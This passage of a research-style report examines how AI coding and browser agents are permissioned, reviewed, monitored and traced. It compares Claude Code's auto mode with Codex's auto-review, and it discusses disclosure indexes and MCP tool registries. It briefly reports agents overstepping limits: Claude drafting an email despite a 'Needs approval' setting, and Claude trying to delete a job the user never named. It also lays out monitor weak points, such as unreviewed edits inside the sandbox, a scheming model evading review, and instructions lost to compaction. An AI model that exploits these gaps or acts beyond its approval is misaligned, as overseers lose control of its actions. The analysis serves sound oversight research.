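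An agent's developer seems to predict disclosure better than its autonomy does. All four system cards come from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which build their own models and already publish safety reports about them. Chat agents range from Claude Code, which has information in all eight safety fields, to Manus and Moonshot AI's Kimi, which each have it in only one. Differences between chat and browser agents can't explain that gap.

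### What a blank field means

A blank field means that the annotators found no public document, so the safeguard may still exist. The Index marks these cases "None found" and reserves "None" for confirmed absence. A company may test its agent thoroughly and keep the results private, perhaps because they would help attackers. Blanks under known incidents are especially hard to interpret, since they may also mean that nothing has gone wrong. Claude Code's record, which has no blanks, lists a cyber espionage campaign under known incidents.

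Companies could have filled many of these gaps. Staufer and colleagues sent them draft entries and gave them four weeks to reply, but only 4 of the 30 gave substantive comments. Most entries therefore rely on information that outsiders could find in English or Mandarin. In the revision between February and May, the number of blanks rose from 198 to 227 of the 1,350 fields, and the number of agents with known incidents or security concerns rose from five to eight.

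Disclosure about enterprise agents also has gaps because platforms such as Zapier and Salesforce offer optional guardrails and let each customer choose which ones to use. The platform's documentation can list the options but can't show which ones a particular customer has switched on. The customer can't inspect the model, so a full account of the agent's controls would need information from both companies.

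A filled field shows only that a developer has described a control, which may work badly or go unused. The description can also become outdated. For example, Claude Code's entry describes a product that asks for approval before editing files or running commands, but this is no longer the default in a terminal.

For similar reasons, the Index can't establish a trend. Its predecessor, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), covered 67 systems with 33 fields each, using information available at the end of 2024. Thirteen of those systems (19%) had a public safety policy, five had published internal safety evaluations and six had published external ones. In the 2025 Index, 15 of 30 agents refer to a safety framework. This difference may not reflect progress, because the second Index concentrates on prominent products, whereas 18 of the earlier 67 systems came from academic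 projects. Only nine fields carried over unchanged. The drop in developers' response rate, from 36% to 23%, may also reflect the loss of academic groups, which had replied more often.

### Scoring the code instead

An agent's code can be used to check its developer's description without running the agent. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) inspected orchestration code, which makes up an agent's harness. They tried the method on applications built with AutoGen, Microsoft's open-source framework for building agents. The authors include employees of Microsoft and GitHub, and one helped create AutoGen.

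They rate five attributes separately, each at one of three levels.

| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Preset tools for specific actions | Can run arbitrary code |
| Environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | Runs in a container that protects the host machine | Can reach both the internet and the host machine |
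| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of interactions | Flexible, but with a limit on rounds | No limit |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

To assign a rating, an inspector looks for particular settings in the code, such as AutoGen's `human_input_mode`. An application gets the lowest autonomy rating for that attribute if the developer sets the mode to `ALWAYS`, a middle rating for `TERMINATE` or a mixture of settings, and the highest rating for `NEVER`. For orchestration, the inspector checks whether the developer has capped the number of rounds or automatic replies.

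Three researchers scored ten applications and reached a consensus. Eight got the highest rating for actions, and seven for the human-in-the-loop attribute. None got it for observability, because all ten kept logs or displayed their activity. Cihon and colleagues suggest that this openness may be typical of open-source developer tools, and that closed products may show their users less.

The researchers' initial ratings agreed reasonably well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Agreement was much lower for actions, at 0.30, because developers can add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other frameworks, which a search for standard settings may miss. This is a serious weakness because an agent's tools largely determine how much damage it can do.

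The ratings for human involvement also have problems. Dream Team and GraphRag_Ollama, two of the ten applications, each have one subagent that consults a person and others that don't. The mixed-settings rule should apparently place both in the middle, but the consensus rating is the highest level of autonomy for Dream Team and the lowest for GraphRag_Ollama. The scale also doesn't account for what the agent asks about. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click, and conclude that the answer may depend on which actions require approval.

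Code can't show how the model will behave on a real task or how carefully a user will read the model's requests. It also can't show how autonomous a product will be when users choose the settings, as they can in several of the ten applications. Outsiders can't inspect the code of most commercial agents, because 23 of the 30 products in the 2025 Index are fully closed. For the open ones, Staufer and colleagues read the documentation instead of the code.

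Inspecting the code showed that most of the applications kept AutoGen's default settings for human oversight and other controls, which would be hard to learn from marketing material. But Composio's developers consistently overrode the default that runs code inside a protective container. Ten applications are too few to show how common either choice is, but they suggest that a framework's designers can shape the controls on many agents that other people build.

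## Inspection of products: how permission systems work

Trying an agent or reading its technical manual closely can reveal details that the Index's summary fields leave out, such as which check comes first and what information that check uses. Anthropic and OpenAI document their coding agents in enough detail for a reader to follow a single action from request to result.

### Five layers of control

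| Layer | What it settles | What applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Access rights and credentials | Which systems and data the agent's login can reach | The remote system, such as the server that hosts a repository |
| Sandbox | Which files and network addresses a running command can reach | The operating system or a container |
| Permission rules | Whether to allow, deny or ask about actions that match a pattern | The harness |
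| Automated review | Whether a particular action looks safe and authorised | A second model |
| Permission prompt | Whether a person consents to a particular action | The user |

Rules, automated review and permission prompts determine whether an action starts. Access rights and the sandbox then limit what it can reach.

The order of the checks varies by product. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, the harness first compares an action with the user's rules. If no rule settles the matter, read-only actions and most file edits in the project folder go ahead. In auto mode, nearly everything else goes to the reviewing model, which Anthropic calls the classifier. In Codex, the sandbox comes first. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands that can run inside the sandbox need no approval in the standard setting, and the agent has to request approval for anything that crosses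 the sandbox's boundary.

Adding a rule to a permission system can remove a check. In Claude Code, a deny rule holds in every mode, but an allow rule usually lets an action run before the classifier has checked it.

### The same push to two repositories

Suppose the agent from the bug fix has committed its repair to auth.ts and now runs `git push origin main`. The name "origin" stands for the address of a shared repository, and "main" is the branch, or line of development, that the push updates. The address can differ between developers' machines. If it points to the company's private repository, the push delivers the fix to colleagues, but if somebody has changed it to point to a public repository of sample code, the same command publishes the company's login code.

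Access rights may not separate the two cases. The hosting server accepts a push from any login with write access to the repository, and a developer's own login may well have write access to both repositories. A credential restricted to the private repository would stop the leak however the agent worded its command. It wouldn't stop the agent from pushing a password to the private repository, because access rights don't restrict what an authorized login can write.

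In Codex's default sandbox, commands have no network access and can't write to the `.git` folder, where git keeps a project's history, so both the commit and the push need approval. If the user allows network access to chosen domains, the sandbox treats the two pushes the same way when both repositories are on the same hosting service.

Because permission rules match only a command's text, a rule that allows or denies `git push origin main` does the same to both pushes.

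Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated check on whether a push would go to a public, private or trusted destination. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the classifier by default lets Claude push to almost any branch of the repository it is working in, but blocks content from a private repository from reaching anything public. It also stops treating a repository address as trusted if the address changes during the session. However, it doesn't block a push solely because it has no information about whether the repository is public.

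Open-source projects routinely push to public repositories, so a public destination alone doesn't make a push a leak. Anthropic's rule on confidential material therefore exempts anything that is part of the repository's own work. The reviewer has to consider the content and the destination together.

A permission prompt lets a person decide, and that person may know something the classifier doesn't, such as that the company plans to publish this code next week. But a developer who believes that "origin" is still the private repository has no reason to refuse the command.

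Anthropic has changed how auto mode handles pushes. Its earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, listed pushing straight to the main branch among the actions blocked by default, because it skips review by colleagues. Only pushes to the session's working branch were exempt. Auto mode now allows pushes to both branches by default and relies more on what the push contains and where it goes. A company that still wants review before anything reaches the main branch can require it on the server, where the agent's permission mode has no effect.

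### Specifying, deriving and enforcing a policy

The right permissions also depend on the user. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) describes a hypothetical product that sends passport details only to recognised airlines. This rule would be too strict for someone who books through a specialist travel service and too loose for someone who never wants to share a passport number. The paper reviews 21 proposed systems that let permissions differ between users. Eight came from peer-reviewed papers, 12 from preprints and one from an open-source project.

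A permission system's work can be divided into three stages: specification, derivation and enforcement. In specification, the user states a policy, perhaps by choosing "always", "once" or "never" from a menu, writing a sentence, or writing code. In derivation, the system produces its internal policy. Some systems use the user's choice exactly as given. Others have a model translate the user's sentence into formal rules, or predict a suitable policy from the task without asking the user for one. In enforcement, the system checks the agent's actions against the internal policy while the agent runs.

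Enforcement can be deterministic or depend on a model. Deterministic code always gives the same answer to the same input. It could check the repository address of each push against an approved list, which would stop the leak to the sample-code repository every time. It would also block a legitimate push to a new repository until someone updated the list. A model can judge cases that nobody listed, but it may judge similar cases differently, and it is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model reads.

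Deterministic code can reliably enforce the wrong rule, for example if a model mistranslates the user's instruction to "only send my passport number to airlines". Michael and Roesner also classify as deterministic a system that asks the user about each action. The prompt may appear every time, but the answer depends on the person, so the label is of little help in judging how well such a system works.

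Michael and Roesner looked for low user effort, formal specification (rules with a precise mathematical or logical meaning) and deterministic enforcement in 21 systems. Twelve aim for low effort, 11 have some kind of formal specification and 12 enforce their policies deterministically. Michael and Roesner conclude that none fully combines all three. They consider AC4A and PRUDENTIA the closest, but AC4A lacks a concrete formal basis for its rules and PRUDENTIA interrupts users too often.

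Their own classification makes this conclusion less certain. FORGE appears in all three of their lists because its users write policies in ordinary language, its rules use a formal logic language called Datalog, and its enforcement code calls a model only if the user's policy says so. They don't explain why FORGE doesn't count as combining all three properties. Even if it does, the combination is rare. None of the 21 projects has formally verified that its enforcement code is correct, and only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

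### Many prompts or opaque review

In late May and early June 2026, Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork (Anthropic's desktop agent), ChatGPT's chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode and Codex. They set up each agent in a clean environment, gave it access to a test email account or a folder if it offered those permissions, and assigned it tasks under each available setting. Then they revoked the access and checked whether the agent could still use the account or folder.

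ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval of every action that a permission covered, and the inspection found no way to approve actions in advance. Agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings for the browser and opened Gmail without the approval that chat mode needed. This is compatible with the checkout approvals that Staufer and colleagues recorded, because a product can pause at a payment without letting users set their own rules.

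The Claude chatbot has three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude created an email draft without asking. The browser's log showed that the product had marked the request as not needing approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this behavior on at least three occasions in June and July and reported it to Anthropic. They attribute the behavior to a model that reviews some actions without telling the user, and found no way to turn off this review while keeping the tool.

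The log is good evidence that the product skipped the prompt. The evidence that a model made the decision is weaker, because it includes Claude's own explanation that it had inferred permission from the request. A draft does little harm until somebody sends it, but anyone who selects "Needs approval" would expect to be asked.

Once a Claude Cowork session had permission to read or delete files in a folder, the user couldn't revoke it. New sessions started without the permission, but an old session kept it when reopened. Automated review was more transparent in Codex, where it had an explicit setting and was off by default. However, that setting applied to every tool in the session, so a user couldn't have a model review web requests while approving emails personally.

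Michael and Roesner conclude that commercial agents tend to offer either frequent prompts or automated review that users cannot inspect or control. Their sample covers only five products from two companies, and the products' code is mostly closed. However, users can read the rules behind some automated review. OpenAI publishes the policy that Codex's reviewer follows, and a command in Claude Code prints the classifier's rules. Individual decisions are harder to examine. When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the stated reason is usually the name of the rule that matched, such as the one on data exfiltration (sending data out without authorisation), with no written explanation.

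### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic has moved many users from permission prompts to automated review since those tests. On August 14 it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, and it later extended the default to other plans. In an update dated October 22, it announced that most other Claude apps would follow a week later on the same three plans. Some sessions still start in Manual mode, including runs with no interactive user and sessions at organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law.

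The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and Claude's tool calls, except read-only lookups. Claude Code removes Claude's own messages and tool results. Anthropic describes this process for requests that Claude Code itself sends, but in many sessions Anthropic's servers now run the review instead.

Anthropic removes Claude's messages from the classifier's input so that the agent can't persuade the classifier that a dangerous action is safe. It removes tool results because hostile instructions would enter through them. If a file contains an instruction to post the project's passwords to a website, the classifier never receives the file, but it can still recognise that the user didn't ask for the passwords to be posted. A separate check scans tool results before Claude reads them and adds a warning to anything suspicious.

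A drawback of this design is that a classifier that can't read tool results can't tell whether a job number came from a search or was made up by the model. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked Claude to "cancel my job", and Claude picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Such a classifier can detect only that the user never named that job.

The engineering post describes a two-stage review. First, a quick filter gives a yes-or-no answer, with a bias towards blocking. If it flags an action, the classifier reviews the same information again, this time reasoning through the case, and clears many of the false alarms. Most checks therefore take little compute.

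When it enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends any allow rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as a rule for every command that begins with `python`. A Python program can delete files or send them anywhere. The user may have written the rule to avoid prompts about harmless scripts, but in auto mode it would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier. Narrow rules, such as one for `npm test`, stay in force, and the broad ones return when the user leaves auto mode.

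Users can lift many blocks by giving explicit consent. For example, a force push, which can overwrite a project's shared history, is blocked by default. To lift the block, the user has to name the branch in the message to Claude, so "you can force-push" isn't enough. Consent normally covers one action. It can't lift hard denies, a category that includes data exfiltration. In those cases, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

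Organisations can add rules too. As Anthropic explains, a developer's own exception can override a "soft" block that the organisation has added to the classifier. The exception can't override a deny rule in the organisation's managed settings, because the harness applies that rule before it calls the classifier.

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. Auto mode resumes once the user approves one. If no user is present, Claude Code used to end the run at the limit. It now refuses the action and lets Claude continue, so repeated blocks no longer stop an unattended agent.

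### Codex's approval modes

OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions"), the Chinese version of its guide, recommends "Ask for approval" for most tasks. In this mode, Codex can edit files and run routine commands in the project folder, but has to ask the user before it uses the internet or goes beyond that folder. Two other modes, auto-review and full access, appear in the desktop app's menu only after users enable them in the settings. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* that OpenAI has retired the command-line version's `untrusted` policy, which asked for approval of everything except commands known to be safe.

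OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes auto-review mode as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The sandbox limits and the actions that need approval stay the same, but most approval requests go to a second Codex agent instead of the user. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user in manual mode. The reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven. Codex found a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

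The reviewer assesses each action's risk and how clearly the user authorised it. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can proceed if the policy allows them. High-risk actions also need sufficient authorisation from the user, and the policy always denies critical ones. A user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can deny it again.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's auto-review |
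|---|---|---|
| How it starts | Default for most interactive sessions | The user or an administrator turns it on |
| What goes to the reviewer | Most actions other than reads, edits in the project folder and those a rule settles | Requests to leave the sandbox, and tool calls that need approval |
| Evidence available | User's messages, standing instructions and tool calls | User's messages, the agent's visible updates, tool calls and tool results |
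| If the review fails | The action doesn't run | The action doesn't run |
| Limit on denials | Three in a row or 20 in a session | Three in a row, or 10 of the last 50 reviews in a turn |
| At the limit | Prompts return, or an unattended run continues | The turn ends |

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about whether a reviewer should read tool results. OpenAI's Codex reviewer reads them, so it could check that a job number came from a search. It can also run its own read-only checks. But tool results may include text written by an attacker. Anthropic reports that adding tool results and Claude's messages made its classifier worse at catching actions that exceeded the user's request. That result may not apply to OpenAI's reviewer, which uses a different model and has a different task.

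Neither reviewer normally checks an edit to a project file when it is made, so a harmful change can stay in the project until someone runs or pushes it. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a scheming model, one that strategically hides its intentions, could do damage inside the sandbox without triggering a review.

### Wider action spaces and longer runs

These designs suggest how well each layer should hold up as an agent gets more tools or works for longer.

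| Layer | With more tools | With longer runs |
|---|---|---|
| Access rights | Each new login needs its own limits | Same protection throughout, unless the agent picks up more access |
| Sandbox | Doesn't contain tools that act on other systems | Same protection throughout |
| Permission rules | Old patterns miss new tools and rewordings | Deny rules stay the same, but users may add allow rules |
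| Automated review | Can assess actions that nobody listed | More chances for a wrong verdict |
| Permission prompt | The user has to understand more systems | More interruptions, and delays when nobody is there |

Access rights adapt best to new tools because the remote system applies them, whichever route the agent takes. The data company Snowflake also has a coding agent with a classifier, and Snowflake's *Permission modes* notes that its usual access controls still apply to every database query. If the agent's login can't read the payroll table, the table stays protected even if the classifier approves a query by mistake. However, somebody has to set those limits for each system, and an agent connected to a dozen services may have a dozen logins.

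Automated review needs less preparation, but it still relies on people anticipating what could go wrong. Anthropic's default list has dozens of blocked actions, and recent versions added more, including connecting to neighbouring containers that Claude didn't start. The classifier also needs a list of the systems that belong to the company using it. Anthropic treats any destination that isn't on this trusted list as external, so a wider action space means a longer list to maintain.

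Some new tools reduce what the other layers can check. In Claude Code's Code Mode, Claude writes a program that makes several tool calls. The classifier reviews the program once before it runs but doesn't review each call inside it. Deny rules still apply to the calls, although Claude can run shell commands in forms the rules don't match.

Automated review is also more likely to let a dangerous action through in a longer run, because the agent may attempt more of them. If a reviewer misses 10% of dangerous actions, an agent attempts ten, and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. By contrast, if the agent's credential doesn't give it access to the production database, every attempt to get in with that credential fails, however many the agent makes.

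Instructions can also disappear during a long run. If a user tells Claude "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes even though its default rules would allow them. It finds that instruction by rereading the conversation at each check. When the conversation gets too long, Claude Code compacts it, replacing older messages with a shorter version, which may leave out the instruction. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any restriction that must hold for the whole run.

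The length of a run also affects the two limits on denials differently. Claude Code allows 20 denials over the whole session. If the classifier blocks 1% of the actions it reviews, a session will reach the limit after about 2,000 reviews, even if nothing is wrong. Codex's limit is 10 denials in the last 50 reviews, which requires a denial rate of 20%, however long the turn lasts. Codex's rule is better at detecting a sudden burst of forbidden attempts, while Claude Code's also brings a person back when denials accumulate slowly, if someone is there.

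Permission prompts are least suitable for long runs, because an agent working overnight may wait hours for an answer. Anthropic has tried to limit this delay when Claude Code, in auto mode, attempts to delete a critical folder, such as the user's home directory. The terminal shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown, and if nobody responds, Claude Code refuses the deletion and the agent carries on with other work. This approach is suitable only where refusing is the safe choice.

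These products mostly grade actions, whereas the theories in the earlier section mostly grade agents. Claude Code's classifier checks whether an action is reversible, who owns the thing it affects and whether the user asked for it. The starting mode depends largely on the version, the interface and the organisation's settings, and connecting a more powerful tool doesn't change it. The model matters somewhat, since auto mode isn't available with older models such as Opus 4.5. OpenAI's Codex also bases its recommended mode on the environment. It recommends its standard mode, which allows edits, for folders under version control, and read-only access for other folders, where a bad edit is harder to undo.

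## Traces and tool registries: what can be observed of agents at work

Traces record, step by step, what agents do with their permissions, whereas product manuals describe how those permissions should work. Most traces stay with the companies and developers who run the agents, so outsiders have to rely on registries of published tools and the small share of traces that are public.

### What a trace contains

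Claude Code and Codex both save a trace of each session by default. According to *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), these traces contain the messages, tool calls and results, a timestamp for every event, and metadata that include the model and the permission mode. They also contain the model's reasoning, which both products encrypt.

The table shows a shortened, invented trace of the auth.ts bug fix. The developer is using auto mode, and "origin" again points to a public repository.

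| Time | Event | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | Metadata | Model name; permission mode "auto" |
| 14:02:10 | User message | Request to fix the failing tests and push the change |
| 14:02:16 | Tool call | `npm test` |
| 14:02:31 | Tool result | Three tests failed |
| 14:03:05 | Tool call | Edit to auth.ts |
| 14:03:06 | Tool result | File saved |
| 14:03:11 | Tool call | `npm test` |
| 14:03:26 | Tool result | All tests passed |
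| 14:03:40 | Tool call | `git commit`, then `git push origin main` |
| 14:03:43 | Tool result | Push accepted, with the address of the public repository |
| 14:03:47 | Output | Closing message: tests pass, change pushed |

Zhu and colleagues would count this as one request with five steps, where a step is one pass through the agent loop. A session can contain many requests.

A developer who reads only the closing message learns that the fix is finished. The address appears one line earlier, in the result of the push, but by then the code is public. The trace also doesn't record whether the developer was watching, or whether anyone copied the code afterwards.

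Most requests leave a trace short enough for a person to read. In the 4,265 sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, the median request led to two tool calls, but the mean was 10.8, and 1% of requests led to at least 113. Few people will read a trace that long closely, so companies also use software and models to monitor agents.

### Live checks, alerts and later review

Live checks happen before an action runs, as in Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's auto-review. They are the only kind of monitoring that can prevent an action, but the reviewer has to decide quickly and can't know what the agent will do next.

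An alert on a sequence of actions can catch a problem that isn't visible in any single action. Suppose an agent reads a file of customer records, compresses it and uploads the archive to a website. Each step could be routine, so a monitor would have to connect the upload to the earlier read. Codex's limit on denials is a simple rule of this kind, since it depends on a pattern of denials.

Monitors that look for sequences of actions need the whole history, which the model may no longer have after compaction. Zhu and colleagues found that 9.7% of sessions had at least one compaction, and that about 86% of compactions happened in the middle of a request. If compaction drops one of the user's instructions, a monitor with the saved log can still compare the agent's actions with the original.

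Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards cannot stop them, but it may limit the damage and can consider the results as well as the commands. OpenAI uses a model to review its own employees' coding agents after each run ends. IT Brief UK reports that the system covered tens of millions of runs in five months. About 1,000 triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them because staff had provoked bad behaviour as a test. No real run triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for cases such as coherent scheming.

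With fewer than 1 alert per 10,000 runs, people can investigate every alert. But the low alert rate doesn't show how much the monitor missed. According to OpenAI, the monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, but employees are most likely to report behaviour that is easy to notice. The share of deliberate tests that got past the monitor would be better evidence of how much it misses.

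### What four observers can see

OpenAI can monitor these agents so thoroughly because it supplies the model, owns the product and employs the users. Usually those roles belong to different parties, and each can observe different things about the agent.

| Property | Model provider | Product owner | Deployer | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A guess from the context of one request | Approvals, interruptions and length of runs | The same, for its own agents | Only where logs are public |
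| Goal complexity | A guess from the conversation so far | Steps per request | Steps per request | Only where logs are public |
| Action space | Tools on offer in each request | Tools and permission settings | Tools, settings and the logins behind them | Published tools |
| Generality | Range of tasks across many customers | Range of tasks in one product | Range of tasks in one organisation | Range of published tools |
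| Reliability | Very little | Signs such as users' corrections | Whether the work held up | Whether public projects accepted the work |

A model provider has the broadest view of agents at work. For its study of autonomy, Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from thousands of customers of its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. It could examine each call together with the instructions and conversation that came before it, but it couldn't tell whether a trade that Claude ordered took place, or whether a person reviewed the work later. Sampling by tool call also gives more weight to agents that work in many small steps, because an agent that makes 100 calls to finish a job is 100 times as likely to appear as one that makes a single call.

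Anthropic can't reliably link API requests into sessions, probably because of how agents work. After a compaction, the next request no longer contains the earlier conversation, so it may not match the requests before it. Agents also delegate work to subagents, which have their own transcripts. In *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of sessions that developers chose to share, Claude Code delegated at least one task to a subagent in 48% of its sessions. If one subagent looks up customer records and another emails a summary to an outside address, the provider may receive two requests that look unrelated and harmless. Alerts triggered by sequences of actions won't work well on such traffic.

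A product owner can link these requests because it runs the harness. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, and uses this to measure how long the agent works and when users interrupt it. In June 2026, Liu, Qiu and colleagues analysed 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions from 3.2 million users in *Agentic Coding in the Wild*. Several of them work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub. These studies are large, but each covers only one product, and outsiders can't check them because the companies publish totals but not the logs.

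Deployers have the best evidence of an agent's reliability. A shop that uses an agent to answer customers can see whether a refund was correct and whether the customer complained again. It also knows which logins the agent has, so it could compare the agent's permissions with the controls on it. But the shop's records cover only its own agents, and it has little reason to publish them.

### Privacy and agent identifiers

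Protecting users' privacy can remove the details that matter most for safety. Zhu and colleagues released their traces without the text of users' messages, tool calls or results, keeping only the length of each. Bash, which runs shell commands, is among Claude Code's most common tools in their data. Without the text, researchers can't see whether a Bash call ran a harmless `npm test` or pushed code to a public repository.

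Anthropic's privacy rules limit its research in a different way. Its researchers can't read the underlying API data, so they rely on Claude's classifications, which they check against internal data where possible. To protect customers, they also drop any group of similar actions that comes from too few of them, which could remove an unusual and dangerous use of agents from the results.

An agent identifier is a label that links an action to the agent that took it, and perhaps to the person or company responsible. A 2024 paper by Chan and colleagues, which Anthropic cites, assesses identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to make agents more visible. Stein mentions identifiers as a proposal for websites, where agents can be hard to distinguish from people.

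GitHub's Copilot cloud agent works on GitHub's servers instead of the developer's machine. According to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026), each of the agent's commits names Copilot as the author and the person who assigned the task as co-author, and links to the session log. A colleague who finds a strange change can see who assigned the task and read how the agent arrived at the change.

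A session label could solve the provider's problem too. If every request from one piece of work carried the same label, the provider could link them without guessing. But the customer's harness would have to attach the label and pass it on to every subagent. The provider would also get a fuller record of what the customer's users do, which the customer may not want to share.

Most existing labels are easy to remove. *Agentic Much?* (2026) detects more than 50 coding agents on GitHub from signs such as commit messages, branch names and instruction files, and notes that users can switch all of these off. Stein used similar signs to find tools that people had built with AI help, then checked the method on 197 repositories. Commercial detection software judged that 85 of them had AI-written documentation, but Stein's method had flagged only 24 of those. Some of the other 61 developers may have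 used a chatbot for the documentation and no agent, so the gap may overstate how much agent use the method misses.

### Counting published tools

Stein's March 2026 study examines the tools that developers publish for agents instead of private logs. He searched GitHub and a registry called Smithery for MCP servers. A model checked 73,338 candidates and kept 19,388 servers, which together offered 177,436 tools. It then sorted the tools by what they let an agent do. Human validators labelled samples without seeing the model's answers and agreed with them 81% of the time.

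| Type of tool | Example | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception: reads data | Search for event tickets | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning: analyses data or ideas | Work through a biomedical question | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action: changes something | Send cryptocurrency | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Measured by downloads, action tools rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein attributes the rise mainly to general-purpose tools that let an agent control a browser or a computer. These tools widen an agent's action space more than a tool for one service does, because a browser can reach almost anything with a website.

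The figure is based on download counts, which exist for servers but not for individual tools, so Stein treated each download as one use of every tool on the server. If developers download a server with seven action tools and three perception tools 1,000 times, it adds 7,000 action uses and 3,000 perception uses, even if their agents only ever read data. He also recorded each server's tools only once. The rise therefore means that downloads shifted towards servers with a high proportion of action tools, but it doesn't establish that agents act more often.

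A few servers could account for much of that shift. Download figures were available for only 3,854 servers, from the main registries for JavaScript and Python packages. On the JavaScript registry, 13 servers received 79% of the downloads. Stein acknowledges that misclassifying a few popular servers could affect his results.

The number of downloads can also be higher or lower than the number of tool calls. A developer may install a server once and let an agent call it thousands of times, or install it and never use it. A company that sets up a new virtual machine for every job may download the same server each time. Download counts also leave out cached copies and servers that run remotely. Stein suggests that the counts may mostly reflect what developers are trying out.

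Agents also have tools that aren't in public registries, such as those that companies build privately and those that come with coding agents. Zhu and colleagues found that Claude Code's three most common tools were Bash, Read and Edit, and that the top three tools for each product made up more than 80% of its calls. These tools are built into the product, so nobody downloads them from a registry. The agent could fix auth.ts and push it to the wrong repository without using any tool in Stein's dataset.

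Within those limits, the registries roughly show where developers expect agents to work. Software and other IT tasks account for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Tools for business management, finance and customer service make up 18% of the tools but only 5% of downloads. The download figures probably exaggerate software's lead. On Smithery, which counts uses differently, IT tools accounted for about 80% of uses.

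### Rating the stakes and tracking payments

Stein also estimated how much harm a mistake could do. He matched each action tool to an occupation in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of jobs. Workers surveyed for O\*NET report how much their decisions affect other people or their employer's reputation and finances, and each occupation gets a score from 0 to 100. Stein treated scores below 50 as low stakes and those above 75 as high.

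Most action tools support medium-stakes occupations, such as computer systems administration. Finance is the main exception, with more tools for high-stakes occupations than the overall pattern predicts. Other high-stakes tools include those for managing medication, filing taxes and navigating drones.

The score is for the whole occupation, though, so it can overstate the stakes when a tool does only a minor part of the job. Stein notes that medical tools can process images but don't authorise prescriptions. The score can also understate the stakes, since a systems administrator's tool might be able to delete a hospital's records even though the occupation gets a medium score. To decide what an agent should be allowed to do, an operator would need to know what the tool can change and whether anyone can reverse the change.

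The UK's financial authorities took part in a trial of this kind of monitoring through a collaboration between the AI Security Institute and the Bank of England. A model rated each MCP server on a five-point scale, from lowest to highest: unrelated to payments, only shows payment information, creates a payment request, pays through a service such as PayPal, and makes payments directly. The number of servers able to execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Stein also found a trend towards tools for cryptocurrency, where payments are harder to reverse and regulators have less oversight.

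These counts don't show that agents made any payments, but they give an early signal. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI added their own versions to their chatbots. Stein proposes using registries to spot a trend, then interviewing regulated companies or examining usage data to find out how much agents really do.

This early warning may weaken as agents change. An agent with a browser can pay on a shop's website without any payment tool, so its payments wouldn't show up in the registry. Agents are also helping to write the tools. The share of new MCP servers with signs of AI help in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Stein expects the method to stop being useful if agents start building private tools whenever they need them.

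### AgentLogs and the public record of cloud agents

GitHub's cloud agents leave a much more detailed public record. When a developer gives one a task in a public repository, anyone can read the task, the prompt and the log in the repository's "Agents" tab. For *AgentLogs*, Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) collected these logs without asking developers to opt in. They started from a list of almost two million public repositories with at least ten stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like, and retrieved every available task and log through GitHub's interfaces, one of them undocumented.

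The first edition, in August 2026, had 549,239 sessions from 35,810 repositories. The revised edition runs to September 29 and has 635,886 sessions from 40,565 repositories, along with 75.6 million log entries. Only about 2% of the repositories that Richards and colleagues checked had used the agents. To limit the personal data they hold, they kept each user's login, ID and account creation date but no names or email addresses.

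Most sessions began with a person's comment, review, prompt or assigned issue. A mention of the agent in a pull request (a proposal to merge a change) started 29.5% of sessions, and an assigned issue started 18%. A failed automated workflow started 1.9%, and an alert about security, quality or test coverage started 0.3%. The agents made an average of 45.6 tool calls per session. File operations accounted for 40% of the calls and shell commands for 37%.

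Use of the platform fell from a peak of about 3,000 sessions a day in early April 2026 to about 840 by September. Many developers may have moved to agents on their own machines, which this dataset doesn't cover, so the decline doesn't show that developers are giving up on agents.

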